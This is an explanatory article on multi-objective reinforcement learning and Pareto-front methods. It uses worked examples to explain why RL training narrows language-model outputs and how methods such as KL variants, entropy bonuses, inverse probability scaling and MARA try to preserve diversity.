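# Multi-objective reinforcement learning and Pareto-front methods for keeping behaviour diverse

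## What are a reward vector, a Pareto front and a scalarisation?

In reinforcement learning, a computer system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to increase that reward. The reward is usually one number. Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses several, one for each thing the designers care about, to find good trade-offs between them. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hydro-electric reservoir. Its operators want to produce energy, supply irrigation water and avoid floods, but storing more water for farmers raises the risk of flooding.

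Researchers developed these methods for problems like that one, where people disagree about the right balance or haven't settled on it. Some now use them to prevent collapse, the tendency of a system trained on a single number to concentrate on one or a few behaviours even though others score as well or offer different trade-offs. In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) argue that training a language model on several reward components can keep its answers varied, and that a program searching through those answers then finds better ones. Judging such claims takes some vocabulary, because "varied" has several meanings, each measured differently.

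### Policies, returns and reward vectors

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. In each state, the policy assigns a probability to every available action. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy can take different ones. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model itself.

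The return is the total reward a system collects over a run. In long tasks, a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Because most runs involve chance, researchers compare policies by their expected return, called their value.

In the multi-objective version, each reward is a reward vector, with one component for each objective, and the components have not yet been combined into one number. Adding reward vectors component by component gives a return that is also a vector. In language-model training, a whole response usually receives a single reward vector at its end, so that vector is also the return. For example, the reward vector for a program that a model writes might have one component for each test the program should pass. The standard formal treatment is *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*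 (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014), and the guide by Hayes and colleagues adopts most of its definitions.

Roijers and colleagues give three situations as reasons not to add the reward components together before training. They are replying to Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, who holds that maximising the expected sum of one reward signal captures all that we mean by goals. First, the weights may be unknown during training. A transport planner weighing delay against pollution, for example, may have to wait for tomorrow's price of pollution credits. Second, the weights may be impossible to state, as when a committee must weigh a faster train line against a spoiled view. Third, everyone may know what the users want, but the rule for combining the rewards may not be a simple weighted total. In that case the usual learning algorithms, which rely on rewards adding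 up over time, no longer apply.

Hayes and colleagues also object that engineers guess some weights, train, and adjust the weights until the behaviour is acceptable, so they see only the trade-offs they happened to try. Their example is a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly. A first study used one combined reward and got acceptable results, but a later study tried several ways of combining the objectives and found better policies.

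Diversity is not a goal in itself in any of these definitions. If the weights are known and the scalarisation is a weighted sum, the task is an ordinary single-reward problem, because weighting each reward vector and then adding gives the same result as adding first and then weighting. Keeping the vector is then useful only if it improves training or if more than one behaviour is needed.

### Five behaviours on two objectives

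Suppose a system can behave in exactly five ways, each scored on two objectives where higher is better. For now, a policy picks one of the five and sticks to it. The last three columns show weighted totals, with weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second.

| Behaviour | First objective | Second objective | Total at w = 0.2 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
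| A | 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| D | 0 | 9 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

One behaviour Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B scores 8 and 5 while E scores 3 and 4, so B dominates E. C also dominates E, so nobody who wants more of both objectives has a reason to choose E. None of the other four is dominated. A has the highest first score, D has the highest second score, and B and C each beat the other on one objective. The Pareto front is the set of results that no achievable result dominates, which here is A, B, C and D.

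When each policy is scored with a single number, any two policies are either equal or one is better. Dominance gives only a partial ordering, which rules out E but does not rank the others. The front also depends on what is achievable. If a sixth behaviour scored (9, 6), it would dominate both B and C, and the front would consist of A, D and the new behaviour. A learning algorithm can compare only the behaviours it has found so far, so its front is an estimate that later discoveries can change.

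### Scalarisation and the weighted sum

A scalarisation is any rule that turns a reward vector into a single number. The most common is the weighted sum, which multiplies each component by a fixed weight and adds the results. By convention the weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

The totals are 10w for A, 5 + 3w for B, 6 − 2w for C and 9 − 9w for D. D wins when w is below 1/3, B wins when w is between 1/3 and 5/7, and A wins when w is above 5/7. At equal weights, B wins with 6.5. C beats D only when w is above 3/7 and beats B only when w is below 1/5. These ranges don't overlap, so no weight makes C the winner, although none of the others dominates it.

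The winner stays the same over a wide range of weights and then changes abruptly. Every weight between 1/3 and 5/7 gives B. In *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, Bachtler (2026) proves more generally that, under mild conditions, the set of all possible weights splits into convex regions, one for each corner point of the front, and neighbouring regions meet where two points tie. Trying many weights may therefore yield few behaviours. A designer who tried w = 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 would train four times and get B each time.

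A supported point is a point on the Pareto front that is best under some weighted sum. A, B and D are supported, and C is unsupported. *ParetoChat* (2026) describes supported points geometrically as lying on the boundary of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the achievable points. C lies inside that boundary, in a dent between B and D.

Bachtler notes that definitions of "supported" conflict in the literature. They differ in how they treat ties. If C scored (4, 7), it would lie exactly on the line from B to D and would tie with both at w = 1/3. Bachtler would count C as supported, but Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues would not, because they require a response to be the only winner for some weighting. If the second objective had zero weight, a behaviour scoring (10, −2) would tie with A, even though A dominates it. Requiring every weight to be strictly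 positive excludes such results.

### Coverage sets

A utility function is a scalarisation that expresses what a user wants. A coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best policy for every weighting or utility function under consideration. If every utility function is a weighted sum, A, B and D are enough, and they form a convex coverage set. If we allow any utility function that never decreases when an objective increases, the set must also include C. For example, a user who insists on at least 6 on the second objective and then wants as much of the first as possible would choose C. The set of all four policies is called a Pareto coverage set.

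How many behaviours a system should keep thus depends on what its users might want. Roijers and colleagues organise their survey around this idea, first asking which utility functions are possible and then deriving the set of behaviours that serves them. They contrast this with treating the whole Pareto front as the goal by definition. Hayes and colleagues agree, because the full front is typically too large, can take a lot of computation to find, and may include many behaviours that no actual user would choose.

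When utility is not a weighted sum, it also matters whether the utility function is applied before or after averaging over runs. Suppose a policy tosses a coin before each run to choose between A and D, and the user's utility is the lower of the two scores. The policy's average scores are (5, 4.5), which give a utility of 4.5. But each run scores either (10, 0) or (0, 9), so its utility is always 0. Hayes and colleagues advise applying the utility function to the average when the user benefits from many runs, and to each outcome when single outcomes matter, as they do to a patient receiving treatment.

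### Three meanings of "diverse behaviour"

Writers use the phrase for three arrangements. In one, a designer trains several policies, such as one network that does A, another that does B and a third that does D. The collection offers a choice of trade-offs, but each network on its own may be entirely repetitive.

A preference-conditioned policy is a single network that takes the weights as an input and is meant to change its behaviour with them, so that it produces D at w = 0.2, B at w = 0.5 and A at w = 0.8. If the user does not change the weights, it can still do the same thing every time.

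A policy can also give different answers to the same prompt. For example, four samples might be A, B, B and D. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues want this variation so that a search procedure can pick from a mixed pool of answers. They assume that the final weighting is fixed and known, and they do not feed it to the model.

The arrangements suit different purposes. A reservoir authority choosing next year's policy has little use for a policy that behaves differently from day to day, and a program that draws a hundred candidate solutions from one model gains nothing from a second model it never calls. Success in one arrangement is weak evidence of success in the others, and researchers measure each arrangement differently.

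### Measuring a set of policies

Hypervolume is the size of the region that a set of results dominates above a chosen reference point. With two objectives, it is an area. If the reference point is (−1, −1), the rectangle from there to B is 9 wide and 6 high, so B alone has a hypervolume of 54. The region dominated by the whole front can be divided into four vertical strips, with heights set by D, C, B and A from left to right. The strips measure 1 by 10, 4 by 7, 4 by 6 and 2 by 1 (width by height), so the total is 10 + 28 + 24 + 2 = 64. E adds nothing because it lies inside B's rectangle.

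B alone therefore reaches 84% of the hypervolume of the full front, so a set that has collapsed onto one good compromise can look nearly complete by this measure. How much each point contributes also depends on the reference point. From (0, 0), A and D would contribute nothing, since each scores zero on one objective. From (−10, −10), removing A would reduce the hypervolume by 20 and removing D would reduce it by 30, compared with 2 and 3 from (−1, −1). Removing C reduces it by 4 in all three cases. Hayes and colleagues object that hypervolume doesn't correspond to any real notion of usefulness, and that one extreme result can raise it greatly even if nobody wants that result. Hypervolume also takes much more computation as the number of objectives grows.

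They describe two other measures. Sparsity, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020, sorts the results on each objective, squares the gaps between neighbours, adds these up over all objectives and divides by the number of gaps in one list. Lower scores are better. The full front scores 23.7, and without C it scores 54.5. But B and C alone score 17 because they are close together, so sparsity should be read alongside a measure of how far the set extends. The additive ε-indicator measures how far the set falls short of the true front in the worst case. For A, B and D it is 1, since B misses C's second score by one point. For B alone it is 4, since B falls four points short of D on one objective. Hayes and colleagues find this indicator more useful than hypervolume, though computing it requires the true front, which researchers seldom know outside small test problems.

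### Measuring a pool of samples

For language models the usual measures concern many samples from one policy. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples, counting the c that pass all the tests, and computing the share of possible groups of k that contain at least one success:

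pass@k = 1 − (number of ways to pick k from the n − c failures) ÷ (number of ways to pick k from all n)

With ten samples and two successes, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − 0.2)³ gives 0.49. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimator assumes the samples are independent draws for the same prompt.

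Pass@k rewards variety indirectly, because repeating a failed answer does not help but a different attempt might. Chen and colleagues saw this when they varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for 100 samples.

Best@k extends pass@k to graded scores by taking the highest score among k samples. Under equal weights, a pool containing A, C and E has a best@3 of 5, and replacing E with B raises it to 6.5. Both pass@k and best@k assume that something can recognise the best sample, which is easy with unit tests. A person who wants one finished answer has no such help, so the quality of a typical sample matters more to them.

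Reward-space diversity is how far apart the reward vectors of a set of behaviours are. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compute it as the average L1 distance over all pairs in the pool, where the L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences on each objective. A and B differ by 2 on the first objective and 5 on the second, so they are 7 apart. A pool of A, B, C and D averages 10.3, and four copies of B average 0. The measure does not take quality into account, so A and E together score 11, more than the entire front, even though B and C both dominate E. On MuSiQue, a reading-comprehension test, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues found that a small model's diversity fell from 0.634 before reinforcement learning to 0.054 after ordinary training on one combined score, while its best@30 rose from 0.423 to 0.728. Much of the variety that training removed was among poor answers.

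No reward-based account of diversity can distinguish two behaviours with the same reward vector. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues state this in setting up their theory, and a coverage set likewise needs only one policy for each vector. If a behaviour B′ also scores (8, 5) but uses an entirely different method, it adds nothing to the hypervolume, and a pool made up half of B and half of B′ has a reward-space diversity of zero. The same is true of two programs that pass the same tests with unrelated algorithms. Conversely, two nearly identical programs can have different reward vectors if a small bug makes one of them fail a test. How well these measures track differences in method depends on how well the designers chose the reward components.

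### GRPO and the KL penalty

Many of the language-model experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative one less likely, but limits how much any one update can gain from changing their probabilities. GRPO uses less memory than an older method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), because it compares responses within the group instead of training an extra network to predict rewards.

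The KL penalty lowers a policy's training objective as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. GRPO as *DeepSeekMath* defines it includes the penalty, but some developers leave it out. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) trained a model for scientific and mathematical reasoning without it because the policy and the reference model would not both fit in the memory of the two processors used.

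## Why does a single reward narrow behaviour, and what can be done without a reward vector?

A policy that always gives the same answer can achieve the highest possible expected reward. Suppose a language model can give three answers to a prompt, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a checker gives the first two a reward of 1 and the third a reward of 0. The expected reward is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.8. The model can raise this to the maximum of 1 by always giving the first answer, always giving the second, or mixing the two in any proportion. If the first answer scored 1.1 instead, the only optimum would be to give it every time. Tasks with many steps also always have an optimal policy that is deterministic, provided the policy can observe everything that affects what happens next.

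*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines rewards that mark each answer as right or wrong. When there are several right answers, infinitely many policies achieve the maximum expected reward. One is the filtered model, which is the original model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Of all the policies that are always right, it has the smallest KL divergence from the original model. In an example with two right answers, it gives the first 62.5% of the time and the second 37.5%, but a policy that always gives the first has the same expected reward.

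These ties make collapse possible, but they don't explain why training so often ends there.

### Why frequent answers pull ahead

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look for the cause of narrow behaviour in training. They simplify the problem to a policy that picks one outcome from a list. Each outcome i has an adjustable number zᵢ, called a logit, and the policy picks it with probability pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Training moves the logits in the direction that raises expected reward fastest.

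Raising zᵢ increases pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other probability pₖ at the rate pᵢpₖ. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the effect on expected reward, which is pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the current average reward. The difference rᵢ − r̄ is the outcome's advantage, aᵢ. Since log(pᵢ/pⱼ) equals zᵢ − zⱼ, the balance between two outcomes changes at the rate

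d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The factor pᵢ appears because the policy learns from its own samples, so it reinforces frequent outcomes more often. In the three-answer example, the average reward is 0.8 and the advantages are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8. Multiplying these by the probabilities gives 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16. The first answer therefore gains on the second at a rate of 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, although both are right.

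Sinha and colleagues conclude that probability ratios diverge exponentially and that collapse is inevitable, whatever the exploration strategy, entropy regularisation or optimisation algorithm. Their equation supports a weaker conclusion. If all outcomes have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't drift, however unequal they are. The probabilities of two right answers diverge only while the model still gives wrong answers, because the rate of divergence is (p₁ − p₂) multiplied by the share of wrong answers. Solving the equations for the example shows how much this slows the process, with time measured as the number of training steps multiplied by the step size.

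| Time | First answer | Second answer | Wrong answer | Ratio of first to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 1.7 |
| 13 | 66.7% | 28.6% | 4.7% | 2.3 |
| 59 | 77.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 3.7 |
| 360 | 88.3% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 7.7 |

The second answer disappears in the end. But the ratio eventually grows only as the square root of time, so someone who stops training once errors are rare will still see both answers.

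An early lead also matters less than the paper suggests when rewards differ. If the first answer scored 0.95 and the second 1, the first would still gain more initially (0.0875 against 0.0675). But as the first became nearly certain, the average reward would approach 0.95 and the first answer's advantage would approach zero, while the second would keep an advantage of about 0.05 and eventually overtake it. With a finite number of samples, the model might never produce the second answer again, and so never learn that it scores higher.

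The choice of algorithm also matters. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) models training as a process in which each answer's probability grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average. Under GRPO, two right answers have equal scores, so their ratio stays at 5 to 3 and the example ends at the filtered model. However, the ratio can drift by chance. If one batch happens to contain too many copies of the second answer, that answer's share rises and the next batch starts from the new ratio. Over many batches, this drift can eliminate answers, much as chance eliminates gene variants in a small population.

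Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar find that under STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, the more frequent of two right answers eventually displaces the other. The log-ratio of their probabilities grows at (p₁ − p₂) divided by the share of right answers, or 0.25 in the example, and this growth does not slow as errors disappear. DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, pushes the probabilities of right answers towards equality. All these results assume that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, but in a real network the answers share parameters, so training on one also changes the others.

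### What a KL penalty does to the optimum

With a KL penalty of strength β, training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy π_ref. That objective has a single best policy, known as a Gibbs distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here R(y) is the reward of answer y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this formula that the penalty prevents collapse, because if the reference policy gives every answer some probability, so does the optimal policy. The derivation is correct, but the probabilities can be too small to matter.

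GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two answers by dividing one Gibbs probability by the other, which removes Z:

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β

If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, the ratio of their probabilities after training grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.001, a common setting, an answer that scores 0.1 more is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, or roughly 10⁴³. At β = 0.1 it is only 2.7 times as likely, but the policy also gives many more poor answers.

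If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the answers keep the ratio they had in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. If the original model gave one right answer 1,000 times as often as another, the ratio stays at 1,000 to 1. When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which matters more. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common answer scored 0.75 and a rarer one scored 1.0. The formula predicts that the optimum switches from the common answer to the rarer one as β falls below 0.132, and the trained policies switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

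They also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number. Most settled on 1, which the original model already favoured. The Gibbs formula predicts a lasting preference for 1, but it can't explain the runs that settled on 2, so chance during training must also have contributed.

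Dymetman identifies a further obstacle. As β approaches zero, the Gibbs optimum approaches the filtered model, which keeps the original variety among right answers. But a network may be unable to represent the filtered model, while nearly any network can memorise one right answer. In a toy experiment, a model generates three symbols from an alphabet of three, and a sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match. The model's prediction of the third symbol depends only on the second. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol throughout, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of the nine valid sequences. Even a model that could represent the filtered model collapsed when Dymetman trained it with a very small β from the start. Starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the problem.

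Several researchers therefore replace the reverse KL divergence used in the standard penalty. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own answers, so it barely penalises the policy for ceasing to give some of them. Forward KL averages over answers from the distribution the policy is compared with, so it rises steeply when the policy neglects any of them. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame reverse KL for the loss of diversity. Dymetman, a co-author, reports that their variants closer to forward KL kept more diversity but lost some precision. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) adds an approximate forward KL to GRPO by comparing the policy with a reward-based target within each group of samples. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, used forward KL or a related divergence to keep the policy close to the original model, and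 improved both pass@1 and pass@k on maths and database-query tasks.

In the toy experiment, when Dymetman fitted the restricted model to the filtered model by forward KL, it kept far more variety but produced valid sequences only 39% of the time, against 35% before any training. GX-Chen and colleagues add that putting a forward KL penalty on the reward objective is different from minimising forward KL to a good target. The penalised objective still leaves equally rewarded answers in their original ratio.

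### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds αH(π) to the expected reward, where the entropy H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y) is highest when all answers are equally likely. The optimal policy is proportional to exp(R(y)/α), so the reference policy's bias disappears and equally good answers become equally likely. With α = 0.5, the probabilities in the three-answer example are about 47%, 47% and 6%.

The bonus also spreads probability over wrong answers. With 1,000 wrong answers instead of one, the same setting would make 98.5% of the output wrong. Lowering α to 0.1 would reduce this to about 2%. A language model can write far more than 1,000 wrong answers, so α has to be small. Small differences in reward then become large differences in probability again, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out.

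Entropy also depends on what the designer counts as an answer. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both early in training but by the end went to the first nearly every time. Even a policy that chose evenly among all 42 paths would have reached the first destination 83% of the time.

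For text, the corresponding problem is that different wordings of one idea count as different answers. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar propose adding αH − bQ, where Q is the sum of k(y, y′)π(y)π(y′) over all pairs of answers and k measures how similar two answers are. The second term penalises a policy for concentrating on similar answers. They apply it only to pairs of correct answers, so that the model isn't rewarded for varied wrong answers.

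Their analysis also quantifies the loss of accuracy. At the optimum, the probability of a wrong answer relative to a right one is approximately exp(−(1 − c)/ε), where ε is the total weight on entropy and c is the strength of the similarity penalty on that right answer. With ε = 0.1, raising c from 0 to 0.5 makes each wrong answer about 150 times as likely relative to the right one. The term also requires a similarity measure that compares methods rather than wordings.

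### Scoring a set of attempts together

Another approach gives one score to a whole set of attempts. In Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, the score for n attempts is

f = (average reward of the n attempts) × d

where d measures how varied the set is, and both factors lie between 0 and 1. Multiplication prevents the policy from collecting the bonus by failing in many ways. Four different failures score 0, as do four identical successes if d is 0 for identical attempts. A maximally varied set in which half the attempts succeed scores 0.5. If the designers added the two factors instead, four different failures would earn as much as four identical successes.

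The algorithm raises the probability of every attempt in a set if the set scored above average, and lowers it if the set scored below. Hamid and colleagues want this because it preserves unusual attempts that don't yet succeed. But it also makes a failed attempt more likely whenever the others in its set succeed, and gives the policy less precise information about which attempt was responsible for the score.

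They built the objective into PPO. From selected states along a run, the program starts eight new attempts and groups them into sets of four. The method raised success rates and substantially increased pass@k coverage on BabyAI and MiniGrid, two families of small grid-world tasks, and on the Algorithmic Creativity tests. Restarting from intermediate states requires an environment that the program can reset, which is easy in a simulator and usually impossible in the physical world. The extra attempts also require more computation, and the designers must still choose d. One could instead treat variety as a separate objective with a required minimum, but that brings back multiple objectives.

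### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues' own remedy removes the factor pᵢ from the update. Inverse probability scaling replaces each reward r with r/p, where p is the outcome's current probability, treated as a constant when computing the gradient. The logits then change at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢ × (sum of all rewards)

In the three-answer example, the sum of rewards is 2 and the rates are 0, 0.4 and −0.4. The second answer now catches up with the first. The process stops when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, here 50%, 50% and 0%.

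The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates p by counting how often each outcome appears in the group of samples. It divides the reward by that frequency or by a minimum value ε, whichever is larger, so that rare outcomes don't cause huge updates. If a group of eight contains five copies of one right answer and three of another, their rewards of 1 become 1.6 and 2.67.

The main language-model experiment uses HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems that each have several valid solutions, all of which a program can list. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B, a small open model, and measured the share of valid solutions that appeared among its samples.

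| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect graphs consistent with some observations | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures consistent with a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical formulas consistent with some results | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The gains are large but sensitive to the settings. On the graph task, results ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% across different group sizes and values of ε, and did not improve steadily as groups grew. The 43.9% in the comparison comes from the best setting, though even the worst slightly exceeded GRPO.

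These tasks suit the method because a program can tell when two outputs express the same solution. If a group contains G different essays, each has a frequency of 1/G. All rewards then grow by the same factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their frequency estimates become noisy when there are many possible outcomes, and that the method doesn't directly apply to algorithms such as PPO that learn a separate value estimate. In the grid with two destinations, the method kept both destinations but still settled on a few paths to each.

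Sampling outcomes in proportion to their reward can give up a lot of reward when rewards are graded. If one outcome scores 1 and a hundred others score 0.05 each, the best outcome is sampled only one time in six, whereas ordinary training would eventually choose it every time.

### Raising the reward of unlikely good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues use the Gibbs formula to correct the reward in advance. Their method, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), leaves the rewards of answers below a quality threshold τ alone. It picks as an anchor z the good answer that the reference policy finds most likely, and gives every answer y at or above the threshold the reward

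R(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

The extra amount exactly offsets the reference policy's preference. With β = 0.1 and original probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the first answer keeps its reward of 1 and the second gets 1.051. The optimal policy then gives both answers equal probability. When the task was to write 1 or 2, many runs with MARA produced the two numbers almost equally often and matched ordinary training on correctness.

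The benefits were smaller on open-ended chat prompts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with one reward model and evaluated it with another. MARA scored 1.45 with a reverse KL penalty and 1.60 with a forward one, while GRPO scored 1.32. MARA produced an average of 4.14 distinct answers with the reverse penalty and 4.62 with the forward one, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 before training, with standard errors of about 0.25. Every trained model scored between 0.186 and 0.193 on a measure of diversity in meaning, below the score of 0.220 before training.

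MARA ignores differences in quality above the threshold τ. If τ is 0.8, an answer scoring 0.81 becomes as likely as one scoring 1.0. A low threshold therefore makes mediocre answers as likely as the best ones, while a high threshold leaves few answers to spread probability over. The correction also adds the most reward to accepted answers that had low probability under the original model. If the reward model wrongly scores some strange text above τ, MARA increases the incentive to produce it.

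Researchers have tested both MARA and inverse probability scaling on drug design, using two reward functions that combine how strongly a molecule binds to its target with how easily chemists could make it. They compared each method with REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for generating molecules. On the less restrictive task, with a score threshold of 0.80, GX-Chen and colleagues found that MARA raised the number of distinct high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834. Sinha and colleagues report a rise from 5,695 to 7,371 with inverse probability scaling.

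At the stricter threshold of 0.85, inverse probability scaling increased the count from 418 to 1,580, but REINVENT alone found 1,614 in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments. The REINVENT results differ more on the second task, which restricts the allowed reactions. At a threshold of 0.80, Sinha and colleagues' REINVENT runs found about one suitable molecule in 5,000 evaluations, while GX-Chen and colleagues' runs found their first 100 in about 1,400 evaluations. Some of the apparent advantage of inverse probability scaling may therefore come from a weak baseline.

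### Training for the best of k attempts

Designers can also train directly for best@k by maximising the expected value of max(R(y₁), …, R(yₖ)). With right-or-wrong rewards, this is pass@k, which equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for a success rate of p. A small increase in p raises pass@k by about k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times that increase. For k = 8, this factor is about 5.6 when p is 0.05 and 0.06 when p is 0.5, so training concentrates on problems the model rarely solves.

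Hamid and colleagues describe a method that Tang and colleagues proposed in 2025 for assigning credit under such objectives. Each attempt gets the score of the whole set minus the score of the set without that attempt. Suppose the set's score is the highest score of any attempt in it. If one attempt in four succeeds, it gets a credit of 1 and the others get 0. If two or more succeed, all four get 0, because removing any one attempt leaves the maximum unchanged.

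Training for the best of several attempts can give worse results to anyone who uses a single answer. Suppose a safe approach always scores 0.5, while a risky one scores 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 otherwise. The best of four risky attempts averages 0.76, so training for the best of four favours the risky approach, even though a single risky attempt averages only 0.3.

Best-of-k training doesn't always produce variety. If the model can identify the highest-scoring answer to a prompt, giving that answer k times is optimal. Variety helps when the model can't tell which answer will score best. Suppose one of two answers is right, with equal probability, and the prompt doesn't indicate which. A single attempt succeeds half the time, whichever answer the model gives. With two attempts, a model that repeats its answer still succeeds half the time, while one that chooses at random each time succeeds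 75% of the time.

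## Which trade-offs can a weighted sum reach?

In the five-behaviour example, no behaviour dominates C, which scores 4 and 6, yet C never has the highest weighted total. If we plot each behaviour as a point, with the first objective on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, points with equal weighted totals lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. If we slide this line up and to the right without turning it, the last point it touches has the highest total. C is one unit below the straight line from D (0, 9) to B (8, 5), so the sliding line always reaches at least one of B and D after it has passed C.

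The average of B's and D's totals is higher than C's total by 1 − w, so at least one of the two has a higher total than C whenever w is below 1.

### Tossing a coin between B and D

A system can achieve that average by choosing between B and D at random, with equal probability, before each run. Its average scores are then (4, 7), which dominate C. More generally, choosing B with probability p and D otherwise gives averages of (8p, 9 − 4p), which dominate C for every p from 1/2 to 3/4. At p = 3/4 the averages are (6, 6).

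Whether C belongs to the Pareto front therefore depends on whether policies may act at random and whether users care about averages. If both are true, the front consists of two straight segments, from D to B and from B to A, and C lies below them.

### Why the achievable averages have no dents

The same thing happens in every decision process with finitely many states and actions. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that the expected discounted returns of all stochastic policies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Each corner is the expected return of a deterministic policy. In the example, the polytope is a quadrilateral with corners A, B, D and E. C is also a deterministic policy but lies in the interior.

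The proof by Li and colleagues assumes that a run has some chance of starting in any state, and it covers only policies that depend on the current state alone. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that policies that also use earlier states add nothing to the set.

Luo and Pappas (2026) prove a version for long-run averages in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*. They assume that, under any fixed policy, the system eventually settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. Their method also explains where the flat sides come from. Under a given policy, the system spends some share of its time in each state taking each action. These shares can't be negative, they add up to 1, and the system must enter each state as often as it leaves it. These conditions are linear, so the possible shares form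 a polytope, and its corners belong to policies that take one fixed action in each state. A policy's average on an objective is the sum of the shares, each multiplied by the matching reward. This calculation is also linear, so the possible averages form a polytope too.

The argument works only if every objective refers to the same environment. Grand-Clément also considers returns under different models of the environment, such as an optimistic and a pessimistic forecast. The returns of policies that depend only on the current state can then form a non-convex set. Even maximising the equally weighted sum of two such returns is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a proof that the values of policies that satisfy its safety constraints still form a convex polytope.

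### Corners, edges and ties

Luo and Pappas prove that every corner on the Pareto front is best under some set of strictly positive weights. Points between corners can also be best under some weights, but only tied with other points. At w = 1/3, B and D both total 6, and so does every mixture of the two, including (4, 7). If w moves slightly in either direction, B or D beats all the mixtures. Maximizing the total therefore doesn't favour any particular mixture, even at exactly the right weight.

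Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, therefore distinguish between covering the front and selecting a particular point on it. With stochastic policies, weighted sums cover the whole front, because each Pareto-optimal policy is among the best for some weights. But a user who wants (4, 7) can't get it just by choosing weights.

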